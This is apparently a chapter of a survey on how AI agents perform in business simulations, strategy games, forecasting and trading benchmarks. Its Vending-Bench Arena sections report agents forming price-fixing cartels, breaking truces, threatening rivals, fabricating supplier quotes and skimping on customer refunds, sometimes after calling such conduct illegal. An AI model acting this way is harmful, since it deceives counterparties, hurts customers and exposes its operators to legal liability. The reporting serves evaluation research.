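| Model | Vending-Bench 2 (start: $500) | CEO-Bench (start: $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | below $1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |
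| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12.6 million |

Fable 5 scores lowest of the four models in the first simulation and highest in the second, while Opus 4.7 scores highest in the first and loses money in the second. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and an average is not directly comparable with a best run. Still, Opus 4.7 tends to cut costs after a setback, which may explain its drop. Cutting costs is a reasonable way to run a vending machine, where the main task is to buy cheaply and restock, but a software company that stops improving its product slowly loses its customers.

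In both simulations, some models were too cautious. Opus 4.7 stopped investing, and Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Weaker models have the opposite problem and run out of money. In the June version of CEO-Bench, five of the ten models in the main comparison went bankrupt in every run, and Grok 4.20 lasted only 28 days on average.

Agents also have trouble judging whom to trust. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too readily, and in YC-Bench an agent needs written notes to avoid clients who have already cheated it. But notes don't guarantee good decisions. Opus 4.7 kept memos throughout its best run in CEO-Bench, and in them it repeatedly wrote about cutting costs.

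Agents now rarely issue invalid commands, and the top models in Vending-Bench 2 perform steadily through the year and don't overpay for stock as GPT-5.1 did. Agents still have difficulty deciding how much to invest, which customers to invest in, and when to change strategy.

Feedback comes slowest for these decisions, which fits the idea that agents do better when they can check their work quickly. Chen and colleagues varied the competitor, the length of the run and the harness, but not the delays between decisions and results. Shortening only those delays would show how much of the difficulty comes from waiting for feedback and how much from choosing badly even when the feedback is clear.

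## Can agents plan against opponents who respond?

Agents can compete with opponents who respond to them, but an agent's success against fixed opponents only roughly predicts its success against other agents. In a simulated football league, Claude Fable 5 came first both against scripted clubs and against 14 other models, while the model that came second against the scripted clubs came ninth against the other models. In simulated vending markets, agents also make and break price agreements, though there is little evidence that this earns them more.

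### Two sellers on one street

The effect of a price depends on what rivals charge, whereas driving the truck to London in the parcel problem always has the same effect. Agents set prices against rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a round in July 2026 in which the agents all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

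A simplified version with two sellers shows the temptation. Suppose they share 100 customers a day, who all buy from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices match. The table gives each seller's daily profit.

| | B charges $2.15 | B charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2.15 | A $32.50, B $32.50 | A $0, B $64.00 |
| A charges $2.14 | A $64.00, B $0 | A $32.00, B $32.00 |

A and B each earn more at $2.14, whatever the other does. But A's lower price wins all the customers only until B matches it, and then A would earn more at $2.13. If they keep undercutting each other, they stop at $1.52, where each earns $1 a day and another cut would no longer increase profit.

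The sellers meet again every day, which gives them a reason to keep the agreement. Cheating earns A an extra $31.50 a day until B reacts. If B then starts a permanent price war, A earns $31.50 a day less than under the agreement. With 300 days left and a rival who checks prices every evening, A would gain $31.50 and then lose about $9,400. Near the end of the year, though, B has little time left to punish A. If both sellers expect the agreement to collapse on the last day, they have less reason to keep it the day before, and by the same logic the day before that. A good price therefore depends on how fast the rival notices, how it reacts and how much time remains.

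### From Diplomacy to Civilization

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an agent that played the negotiation game Diplomacy against people. A planning module chose its moves, and a language model wrote its messages to other players. In an online league, Cicero finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero's planning came from reinforcement learning on Diplomacy itself, so its success is weak evidence about general-purpose models. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models in 307 games of Civilization V, a strategy game in which eight players build rival empires over hundreds of turns. Every turn, the model received a written report. It chose technologies, policies and one of four routes to victory (conquest, science, culture or diplomacy), and set 34 weights, such as how much to favour attack or new cities.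 The game's built-in program then moved the units. This matters because earlier agents that had to control every unit made little progress in full games.

A game that lasts hundreds of turns has only one winner, which gives very little information about the players, so the researchers trained a separate program to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game at each turn. They converted these estimates into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. In about a quarter of the games, the winner had not been the strongest player by this measure, but correcting for that barely changed the ratings.

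No model consistently did better than the built-in program's own strategy module, which was rated 1500. The best four entries scored between 1491 and 1503, too close to distinguish from the module. A version that chose technologies and policies at random scored 1339. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 161 points means the stronger player comes out ahead about 72% of the time. The models' strategic choices were much better than random ones and about as good as those of a program that volunteers had improved for more than a decade. Developers have released stronger models since the study appeared in April 2026, and those may beat the module.

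The models also favoured different strategies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory, and 78% when a second model summarised the situation for it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues note that players who pursue science at the same time reduce one another's chances, which a good strategist should notice. MiniMax M2.5 usually aimed for a cultural victory but was strongest when it pursued diplomacy. The summaries raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen 3.5's by 75 but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99, another case where the same harness helped some models and harmed another.

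Most models changed their route to victory two to six times per game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was already below one in eight, the average for eight players. The built-in program changed about 20 times. The models may have been slow to anticipate problems, or they may have been right to persist. Some of them did as well as the program with far fewer changes, so the number of changes alone is not a good measure of adaptability.

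### Twenty seasons of football

In FM-Bench, the football simulation by Wang and colleagues, the agent manages one of 16 clubs. Each club chooses its first 25 players from the same pool with the same budget. The agent has 26 tools for buying players, negotiating contracts, investing in training facilities and picking teams. The simulation pauses for decisions about 19 times a season, or 340 to 400 times in all, and the agent can make any number of tool calls at each pause. If the agent is fired or goes bankrupt, it can restart up to three times, but it loses points for doing so.

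Wang and colleagues ran 15 models in two versions of this world. In the solo version, each model faced 15 scripted clubs of varying skill, in three differently generated worlds. In the shared version, all 15 models competed in one league, along with a simple script that followed sensible rules, such as keeping wages below 60% of revenue. The table shows some of the scores, with each model's rank in brackets.

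| Manager | Solo average | Shared league |
|---|---|---|
| Script that sees hidden facts | 95.54 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.94 (1st) | 76.26 (1st) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.49 (2nd) | 39.72 (9th) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.66 (3rd) | 38.44 (10th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.40 (4th) | 47.94 (6th) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.19 (5th) | 62.47 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.15 (9th) | 52.09 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.02 (12th) | 28.44 (12th) |
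| MiniMax M3 | 68.37 (14th) | 44.78 (7th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.90 (15th) | 0.76 (14th) |
| Simple script | 17.05 | 0.13 |

In the solo version of FM-Bench, even the weakest model averaged more than a simple script that follows the same routine every season. The models' results look much worse in Civilization, but there they were compared with an expert system that has been improved for years.

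The better managers took a long time to emerge. In one of the solo worlds, the ranking after five seasons correlated only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten seasons but finished 12th, while Fable 5 was fifth after five seasons and won.

The six first-time volunteers played the solo version. Four used up their restarts between the eighth and thirteenth seasons and scored below the simple script's average. The other two finished with scores of 59.95 and 74.64. The higher scorer spent ten hours on the game and did about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked near the bottom of the models.

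The volunteers still did some things that the models did not. One worked out that players improve and money loses value, so it is always best to sign a contract for the maximum five years. Another released cheap reserve players, then changed this policy after finding that the team needed them when others were tired or injured. A third used a language model to build a helper program that displayed information the game did not show directly. These are the volunteers' own accounts of a few runs, but they suggest that beginners were learning general rules from their mistakes, even though most learned too slowly to keep their jobs.

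### Which habits went with success

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour with their solo scores. The table gives rank correlations, where a negative value means that models showing more of the behaviour tended to score lower.

| Behaviour | Correlation with score | Claude Fable 5 | A lower-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More long-term investment in the last four seasons than before | −0.58 | Fell from 2.4 actions a season to 0.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: rose from 2.4 to 3.3 |
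| Cash held as a share of net worth | −0.50 | 80% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 196% |
| Months left on a contract when renewal talks begin | +0.45 | 18 | Claude Opus 4.8: 10 |
| Tokens used | −0.19 | 31 million | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 194 million |

The first three habits make sense. A training ground finished in the final season has no time to produce better players, and a club that starts contract talks early has more time to reach a deal. But with only 15 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.52 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only the first one is. Part of the second correlation also comes from the scoring rules, which count cash beyond three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value. The researchers call the correlations indicative and propose experiments to test whether the habits cause the success.

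Agents sometimes held too much cash even after identifying the problem. In the tenth season of the shared league, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle money on better players. It made a similar note in the nineteenth season but still finished with about 2,100 million credits in reserve.

Token use probably failed to predict success because each model decides how much to read and do, and doing more doesn't mean choosing well. Gemini 3 Flash took 2,642 actions in the shared league and finished 13th, while Fable 5 took half as many and won. In the solo version, a script that acted at random scored −17.21, worse than the −0.90 scored by one that never acted. A weak model may also use more tokens because the job is harder for it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the same model would improve if it thought for longer.

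Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives evidence from a single model. Opus 4.8 earned less at its "Max" reasoning setting than at "High", although it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context window, so the harness had to compress the model's history more often and the model forgot more.

### Prices that rise with every failed bid

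Suppose a club will sell a player for a secret price between 10 and 30 million credits. If that price were fixed, a buyer could bid 20 million, then 15 or 25 million depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After four bids, the range would be about 1.25 million wide. In FM-Bench, this method is expensive because rejected bids raise the price. Repeated deals with the same club also cost more, and the club suspends talks after too many offers. A buyer does better by estimating the player's value from other evidence and opening with a serious bid.

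None of the models seems to have mastered this. Fable 5 needed nine offers for every completed signing, the median model 30 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 73, while the script that reads the secret prices needs one. Fable 5's figure is also less impressive because in one solo world it made only nine offers in 20 seasons, all in the first two. It mostly stopped using the market, which may have been the right response, since it could not work out the secret prices.

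Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned nothing about the true prices from hundreds of rejections. The average over a whole run can't fully establish this, because a model might bid badly at first and better later. A program that learned only from public information would also be a fairer standard than a script that reads the answer, which no honest buyer can match. At least one volunteer did notice the pattern, reporting that low offers had annoyed sellers and raised the price.

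### Two ways to keep a bad notebook

An FM-Bench agent starts a new conversation at every pause. The simulation supplies the current facts, but the agent's plans and reasons carry over only if it writes them in its notebook. The researchers scored how similar each model's notebook was from one season to the next, from 0 (a complete rewrite) to 1 (no change).

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.91, kept adding entries, so the current situation became hard to find among old entries. Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.20, rewrote nearly everything each season, so no plan lasted long enough to carry out. Fable 5, at 0.39, kept the outline of its strategy and updated the details.

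However, a middling score doesn't guarantee a good notebook, because the score measures how much of the wording changed, not whether the model kept the right things. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.31, exactly the median, and finished last. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the solo version despite its oversized archive. Opus 4.8 had a related problem in the vending simulation, where it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and collected a dozen overlapping notes.

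### When the other clubs are also agents

The solo and shared rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.58, so success against scripts carried over only partly to the shared league. Some of the difference between the rankings is due to chance, because the shared league took place in a single generated world. Wang and colleagues advise treating gaps of a few points in that league as ties.

The clearest difference was how often the title changed hands. In the solo version, each of the four highest-scoring runs ended in a long series of championships. In the shared league, ten different models won the title at least once, and the champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. The researchers attribute this turnover to rivals who adapt, because other clubs outbid the leader for talent. But well-matched clubs would produce the same turnover even if none of them adapted. Three of the 16 managers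 had lost their jobs for good by the eleventh season. If one of the other 13 won the title at random each year, about ten of them would win it at least once in 20 years, and the champion would keep it once or twice.

Fable 5's behaviour is better evidence of adaptation. It made 91 transfer offers in the shared league, compared with about ten in a typical solo run, because rivals were competing for the same players. It won only four titles but built up players and money, which counted toward the final score. Gemini 3 Flash led the league after five seasons but already had a negative net worth. Its notebook entries came to focus on emergencies, season after season, and the board fired it twice.

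### Price agreements between vending machines

Rivals in FM-Bench compete mainly through bids and matches. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents can also exchange e-mails, goods and money. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents in July knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because the rivals had human pseudonyms. The table shows how three rounds in 2026 ended.

| Round | Result | Price agreements |
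|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 last, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | All three models broke agreements |
| September | GPT-6 Sol about $10,500, Claude Opus 5.5 about $8,100, Grok 4.7 about $7,900 | None |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give Opus 5's July result as $11,182, which is its balance on Andon Labs' leaderboard for models that run a machine alone. Competition again reduced earnings in September. Andon Labs reports that all three models earned less in the Arena than alone, and that GPT-6 Sol's average was about 27% lower.

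Claude World describes how, early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, a group of sellers who agree not to compete on price. In May, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 accepted such a proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war and pointed out that it and its partner had deeper reserves. Such a threat can hold a cartel together in the two-seller game.

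Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in four of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its messages concerned coordination.

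In July, the agents were more dishonest. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also made up quotes from competing suppliers to get lower prices.

### Skill, rule-breaking or both?

Collusion shows that these agents consider their rivals when setting daily prices and understand some of the incentives in a repeated game. They recognised that undercutting hurts them all, proposed a common price, watched for cheating and threatened to punish it.

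The results give little reason to think that the agents planned well against opponents who respond. Fable 5 was the only model to propose cartels in June, and it finished last. The September agents earned more without a cartel, but they were different models, so the comparison is weak. Other misconduct, such as skimping on refunds, also brought in little. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If Sol's figure also covers six runs, refunds cost it about $109 a year, which is small compared with its $7,400 balance. A better test of skill would run the same models with and without the ability to e-mail each other and compare their profits.

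The agents colluded even after noting that it could be illegal. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that such a deal might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved toward similar deals. Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, but Andon Labs thought it seemed afraid of getting caught. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds.

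It is less clear whether the agents broke the rules of the test. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and did not list price coordination as an offence. In July, agents could report one another to the management, but every report received only the same automatic reply. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that collusion arises from an ordinary business goal, without any instruction to misbehave. That understates the pressure in at least one version, because *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Some of the agents had also noticed that they were in a simulation, and people who play games such as Diplomacy lie to each other without anyone calling it misconduct.

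The agents seem to understand basic strategy but to be only weakly committed to rules they can state themselves. The weak commitment matters more to a company that wants an agent to set prices, because a human manager who fixes prices with a competitor may be committing a crime, however clever the scheme is.

Banning agreements would not necessarily solve the problem, since prices can rise even when sellers exchange no messages. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had models play a repeated two-seller game. Earlier research had found that such agents drift above competitive prices on their own in this game. They compared three kinds of supervision: recording the agent's decisions, making it reconsider once, and vetoing its price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and reconsidering pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept charging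 above the competitive price under all three.

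## Does live information lead to good forecasts and trades?

Live information makes agents better forecasters, and by the end of 2026 a team of the best agents forecast about as well as human professionals. Agents have done much worse at making money from their forecasts. Early in 2026, six leading models traded with real money on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, and each lost at least 16% in eight weeks.

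### Scoring a forecast on its own

Most strategies depend on forecasts. The operator of the drinks machine should order fewer cans if the chance of a rival's price cut is above 20%, so a poor estimate of that chance can lead to a poor order. Researchers can score the estimate without judging the order by waiting to see whether the rival cuts its price.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here are three invented forecasts:

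| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts its price | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| The supplier delivers late | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| The landlord raises the rent | 0.9 | No (0) | 0.81 |

The average is 0.94 / 3, or about 0.31. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. This forecaster leaned the right way two out of three times but still scored worse than 0.25, because one confident mistake added so much to the total.

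Exaggerating a forecast doesn't improve its average score either. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average, which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21 and a forecast of 100% averages 0.30. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) favors this kind of score over trading profit, which also depends on timing and the size of each bet. It compares an agent with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. If the agent forecast 80% when the market implied 60%, and the event happened, the agent's squared gap would be 0.04 and the market's 0.16, giving the agent an edge of 0.12.

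### From a search to a probability

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own simple bots. Software gathers news about a question and passes it to a model, which then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No, one way it could be Yes, and finally a probability. Its instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. More elaborate bots run several searches at once and combine many forecasts.

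Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, object that agents tend to list points for and against and then pick a number without showing how the points led to it. In their system, the agent first looks for a suitable calculation and searches for the figures it needs. It then looks for evidence that the calculation leaves out and gives each piece a multiplier, which is its estimate of how much more likely that evidence would be if the answer were Yes than if it were No.

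Suppose past price movements give a share a 20% chance of closing above $100 this month, or odds of 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8). The agent finds a strong sales report and gives it a multiplier of 2, which raises the odds to 0.5, or a 33% chance. If the agent then read about the same report in a newspaper and counted it again, the odds would rise to 1 and the forecast to 50%, with no new information. The agent therefore has to merge evidence with a common cause before multiplying.

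Cao and colleagues tested a forecasting system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 on the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary searching agent and 0.149 for the market price. It also beat the prices on Kalshi, although the same system with GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash did not. Most of the advantage on Polymarket came from questions about share and cryptocurrency prices, and almost none came from sports. An agent can use a share's latest price to calculate the chance that it crosses a threshold, while a thinly traded betting contract may be slow to reflect that price. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the system calculates carefully than that it can predict one-off events.

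### About level with the best people

*ForecastBench* (2024) continually compares models with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It draws new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets and economic data. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024 and the best models scored 0.122 (lower is better), even when the models could see the crowd's forecast. By October 2025, the general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

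The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often require judgement about unusual events.

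The announcement is based on finding no statistically significant difference in accuracy. For Google DeepMind's system, the p-value was 0.14, so a gap this large in the superforecasters' favour would appear about 14% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The superforecasters could therefore still be better. They also made their predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that they and the latest models had no questions in common. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this still compares improving models with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

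Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on its market questions, so anyone can match the market by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because about 26 of 527 forecasters with no edge would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but their similar scores on these questions may mean only that both are about as good as the price.

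Metaculus avoids both problems by giving people and bots the same new questions and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for spring, based on 99 shared questions, ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Either side could still have a small advantage, but one as large as in 2025 is implausible.

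This is the strongest evidence that bots have caught up, partly because Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on other questions, so its result on the shared questions was not simply luck. But the result applies to a selected team. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) found a bot in first place in August and bots in five of the top ten positions in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest for both people and bots. De Neufville had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, and he now works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

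### A backtest with 287 questions

Backtests give results sooner than live tests, but the outcome can leak to the agent through the model's training or through its search results. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a leak through training when GPT-5 correctly described the movement of Apple's share price in 2021 without searching. Later information is also hard to keep out of search results, because an old web address can lead to an updated page. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus therefore declined to accept backtests as proof that bots had matched superforecasters.

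Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to block both routes in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. In their test, FABench, agents answer 287 yes-or-no questions as if the date were 1 July 2026, which is after the models' stated or estimated training cutoffs. One question is whether the first estimate of Britain's second-quarter economic growth would exceed 0.6%. Agents could search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July. They could also search the web, but another model first read each page, without seeing the question, and withheld it if it contained later information or had no clear date.

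The researchers convert the Brier score to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The table shows five of the eight models that could search.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
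| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

Searching both sources helped all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain and contains nothing from after the forecast date, so leakage cannot explain most of the improvement. Models that read more pages gained more (rank correlation 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5, the best model without search, read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

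The scores are still modest. Even GPT-6 Astra's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always forecasting 50%. A person who knew in advance that 62% of the answers would be Yes, and forecast 62% every time, would have scored about 51.5. Searching also doesn't always help. On an earlier set of 232 questions dated March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search and 52.6 with the archive, although it could make only 20 tool calls per question instead of 100.

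The researchers could compare the agents with Polymarket prices on 54 of the July questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market. With search, six came within three points of the market, and the best three were slightly ahead. Fifty-four questions are too few to establish an advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 forecasts.

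On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. This is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions. This happens, for example, if the forecaster gives every event a 75% chance and 75% of the events happen.

The agents' research records are better evidence of real mistakes. Several agents trusted a rumoured launch date on social media over a newer official statement. Others applied one coin's production schedule to another coin. When every published estimate of a film's opening sales was too high, the agents repeated the consensus. Overall, search moved 41 questions from worse than 50% to better and 11 in the opposite direction. Seven of those 11 were about finance.

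FABench also has a weakness, because the models that generated some of its questions had access to the outcomes, which may have influenced their content.

### What trading adds

To make money in a prediction market, an agent must disagree with the price and be right often enough to cover its costs. Suppose it correctly gives an event a 62% chance, and the contract costs 61 cents plus a 2-cent fee. The agent expects to receive 62 cents for every 63 it spends, so it loses money on average even though its forecast is better than the market's.

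An agent with accurate forecasts can still lose all its money by betting too much at once. Suppose it finds ten contracts in a row that each cost 60 cents and have an 80% chance of paying $1. If it stakes everything each time, one loss leaves it with nothing, and it has only an 11% chance of winning all ten. If it stakes 15% of its money each time, eight wins and two losses turn $100 into about $155.

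Agents can also trade too often. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed four sets of past Kalshi markets with realistic fees. They found that indiscriminate trading could lose money through costs and bad bets, while a simple rule that accounted for fees could remain competitive. The only language model they tested was the small GPT-4.1 nano, so the results are weak evidence about stronger agents.

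### Three trading tests from 2025

The natural comparison for a trading agent is buying the same assets on the first day and holding them. This strategy requires no forecasts after the first day, and comparing the agent with it separates the effect of the agent's decisions from general market movements. StockBench replayed recent prices and news, while *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) and *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) followed markets live. The last four rows of the table come from *When Agents Trade*, which combined four agent designs with five models.

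| Test and assets | Period in 2025 | Agents' returns | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench: 20 large US stocks | 3 March to 30 June | −2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% |
| LiveTradeBench: 15 US stocks | 18 August to 24 October | +1.8% to +6.3% | Not given |
| LiveTradeBench: ten Polymarket questions | 18 August to 24 October | −57.6% to +20.5% | Not given |
| Tesla | 1 August to 30 September | −38.7% to +40.8% | +46.9% |
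| BioMarin, a drug company | 1 August to 30 September | −13.9% to +23.7% | −6.9% |
| Bitcoin | 1 August to 30 September | −14.5% to +5.0% | +0.7% |
| Ether, a cryptocurrency | 1 August to 30 September | −13.1% to +39.7% | +18.6% |

StockBench states in its summary that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but eight of the 13 models in its results had a higher return. The margins were small. Kimi K2's return averaged 1.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and trading was free, unlike in a real market. In a separate comparison, all the agents did worse than buying and holding when prices fell between January and April, and better when prices rose between May and August.

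Chen, Yao and colleagues also tested whether information helped by removing it. Kimi K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, and to 0.6% without either news or company figures such as earnings ratios. The drops are what we would expect if the information helped, but they are smaller than the variation between runs.

In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models made money on stocks, which probably reflects a rising market more than skill. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. GPT-4.1 had the best return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket. To see whether current information mattered, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each agent had acted some days late. Delays reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2%, but on stocks a delay of two days made almost no difference.

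Agents did not consistently outperform buying and holding in tests by Qian and colleagues, despite the paper's conclusion that they did. Of 20 combinations of agent design and model, none beat this strategy on Tesla, two did on Bitcoin, five on Ether and 16 on BioMarin. BioMarin's price fell, so an agent could do so there by staying out of the market. All five successes on Ether came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which returned 39.66% with every model. Its returns on each of the other three assets were also identical across models, which suggests that the choice of model had no effect on its trades.

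### Real money in 2026

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web, write notes, and buy or sell, but could not put more than 15% of its account into one market.

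All six agents lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%. They also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost 1.1% on average. The agents could look for their own markets on Polymarket instead of using a list chosen by the researchers, as they did on Kalshi, and this freedom may have helped. The smaller loss may also be partly due to the shorter time on Polymarket.

The amount of research an agent did was unrelated to its trading results, but in FABench, the models that read more improved their forecasts more. These patterns come from only six and eight models, so neither is secure. Together they suggest that research improves agents' forecasts but that much of this benefit doesn't carry over to their trades. An agent can also win most of its bets and still lose money. One Grok model won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but it would have lost money if it had paid 80 cents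 for each contract.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), by the FABench researchers and a colleague, proposes taking trading decisions away from the model. The language model supplies the probability, and fixed rules that it cannot override choose the bets, set their size and limit the risk. The researchers ran this system on a live Polymarket account. They have not compared it with the *Prediction Arena* agents on the same decisions. That comparison would show how much of those agents' losses came from poor trading and how much from poor forecasts.

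*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. If they are right, some specialised systems can already trade profitably, which a test of six general models would not show. But founders whose systems lost money have little reason to report it, so without a list of every attempt, nobody can tell whether these profits came from skill or luck.

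### Why a few good months prove little

Investors often summarise a record with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns, both measured per year. The longer the record, the more precisely it shows the average return, and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of time. A rough test statistic for skill is therefore:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

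A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a good record, needs four years to reach it. After four months the statistic is only √(1/3), or about 0.6, and a trader with no skill would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time.

GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio on stocks of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench, at 2.64. Over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, that corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.2. Among 21 independent traders with no skill, the highest t-statistic would average about 1.9.

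A high test statistic can still mislead if the comparison is wrong. In the study by Qian and colleagues, one agent trading Tesla over two months had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which gives a test statistic of about 2.6. Holding Tesla over the same period had a ratio of 6.00 and a statistic of about 2.4. Both results mainly reflect the rise in Tesla's price. To measure the agent's skill, researchers would have to test the difference between its returns and the returns from holding Tesla.

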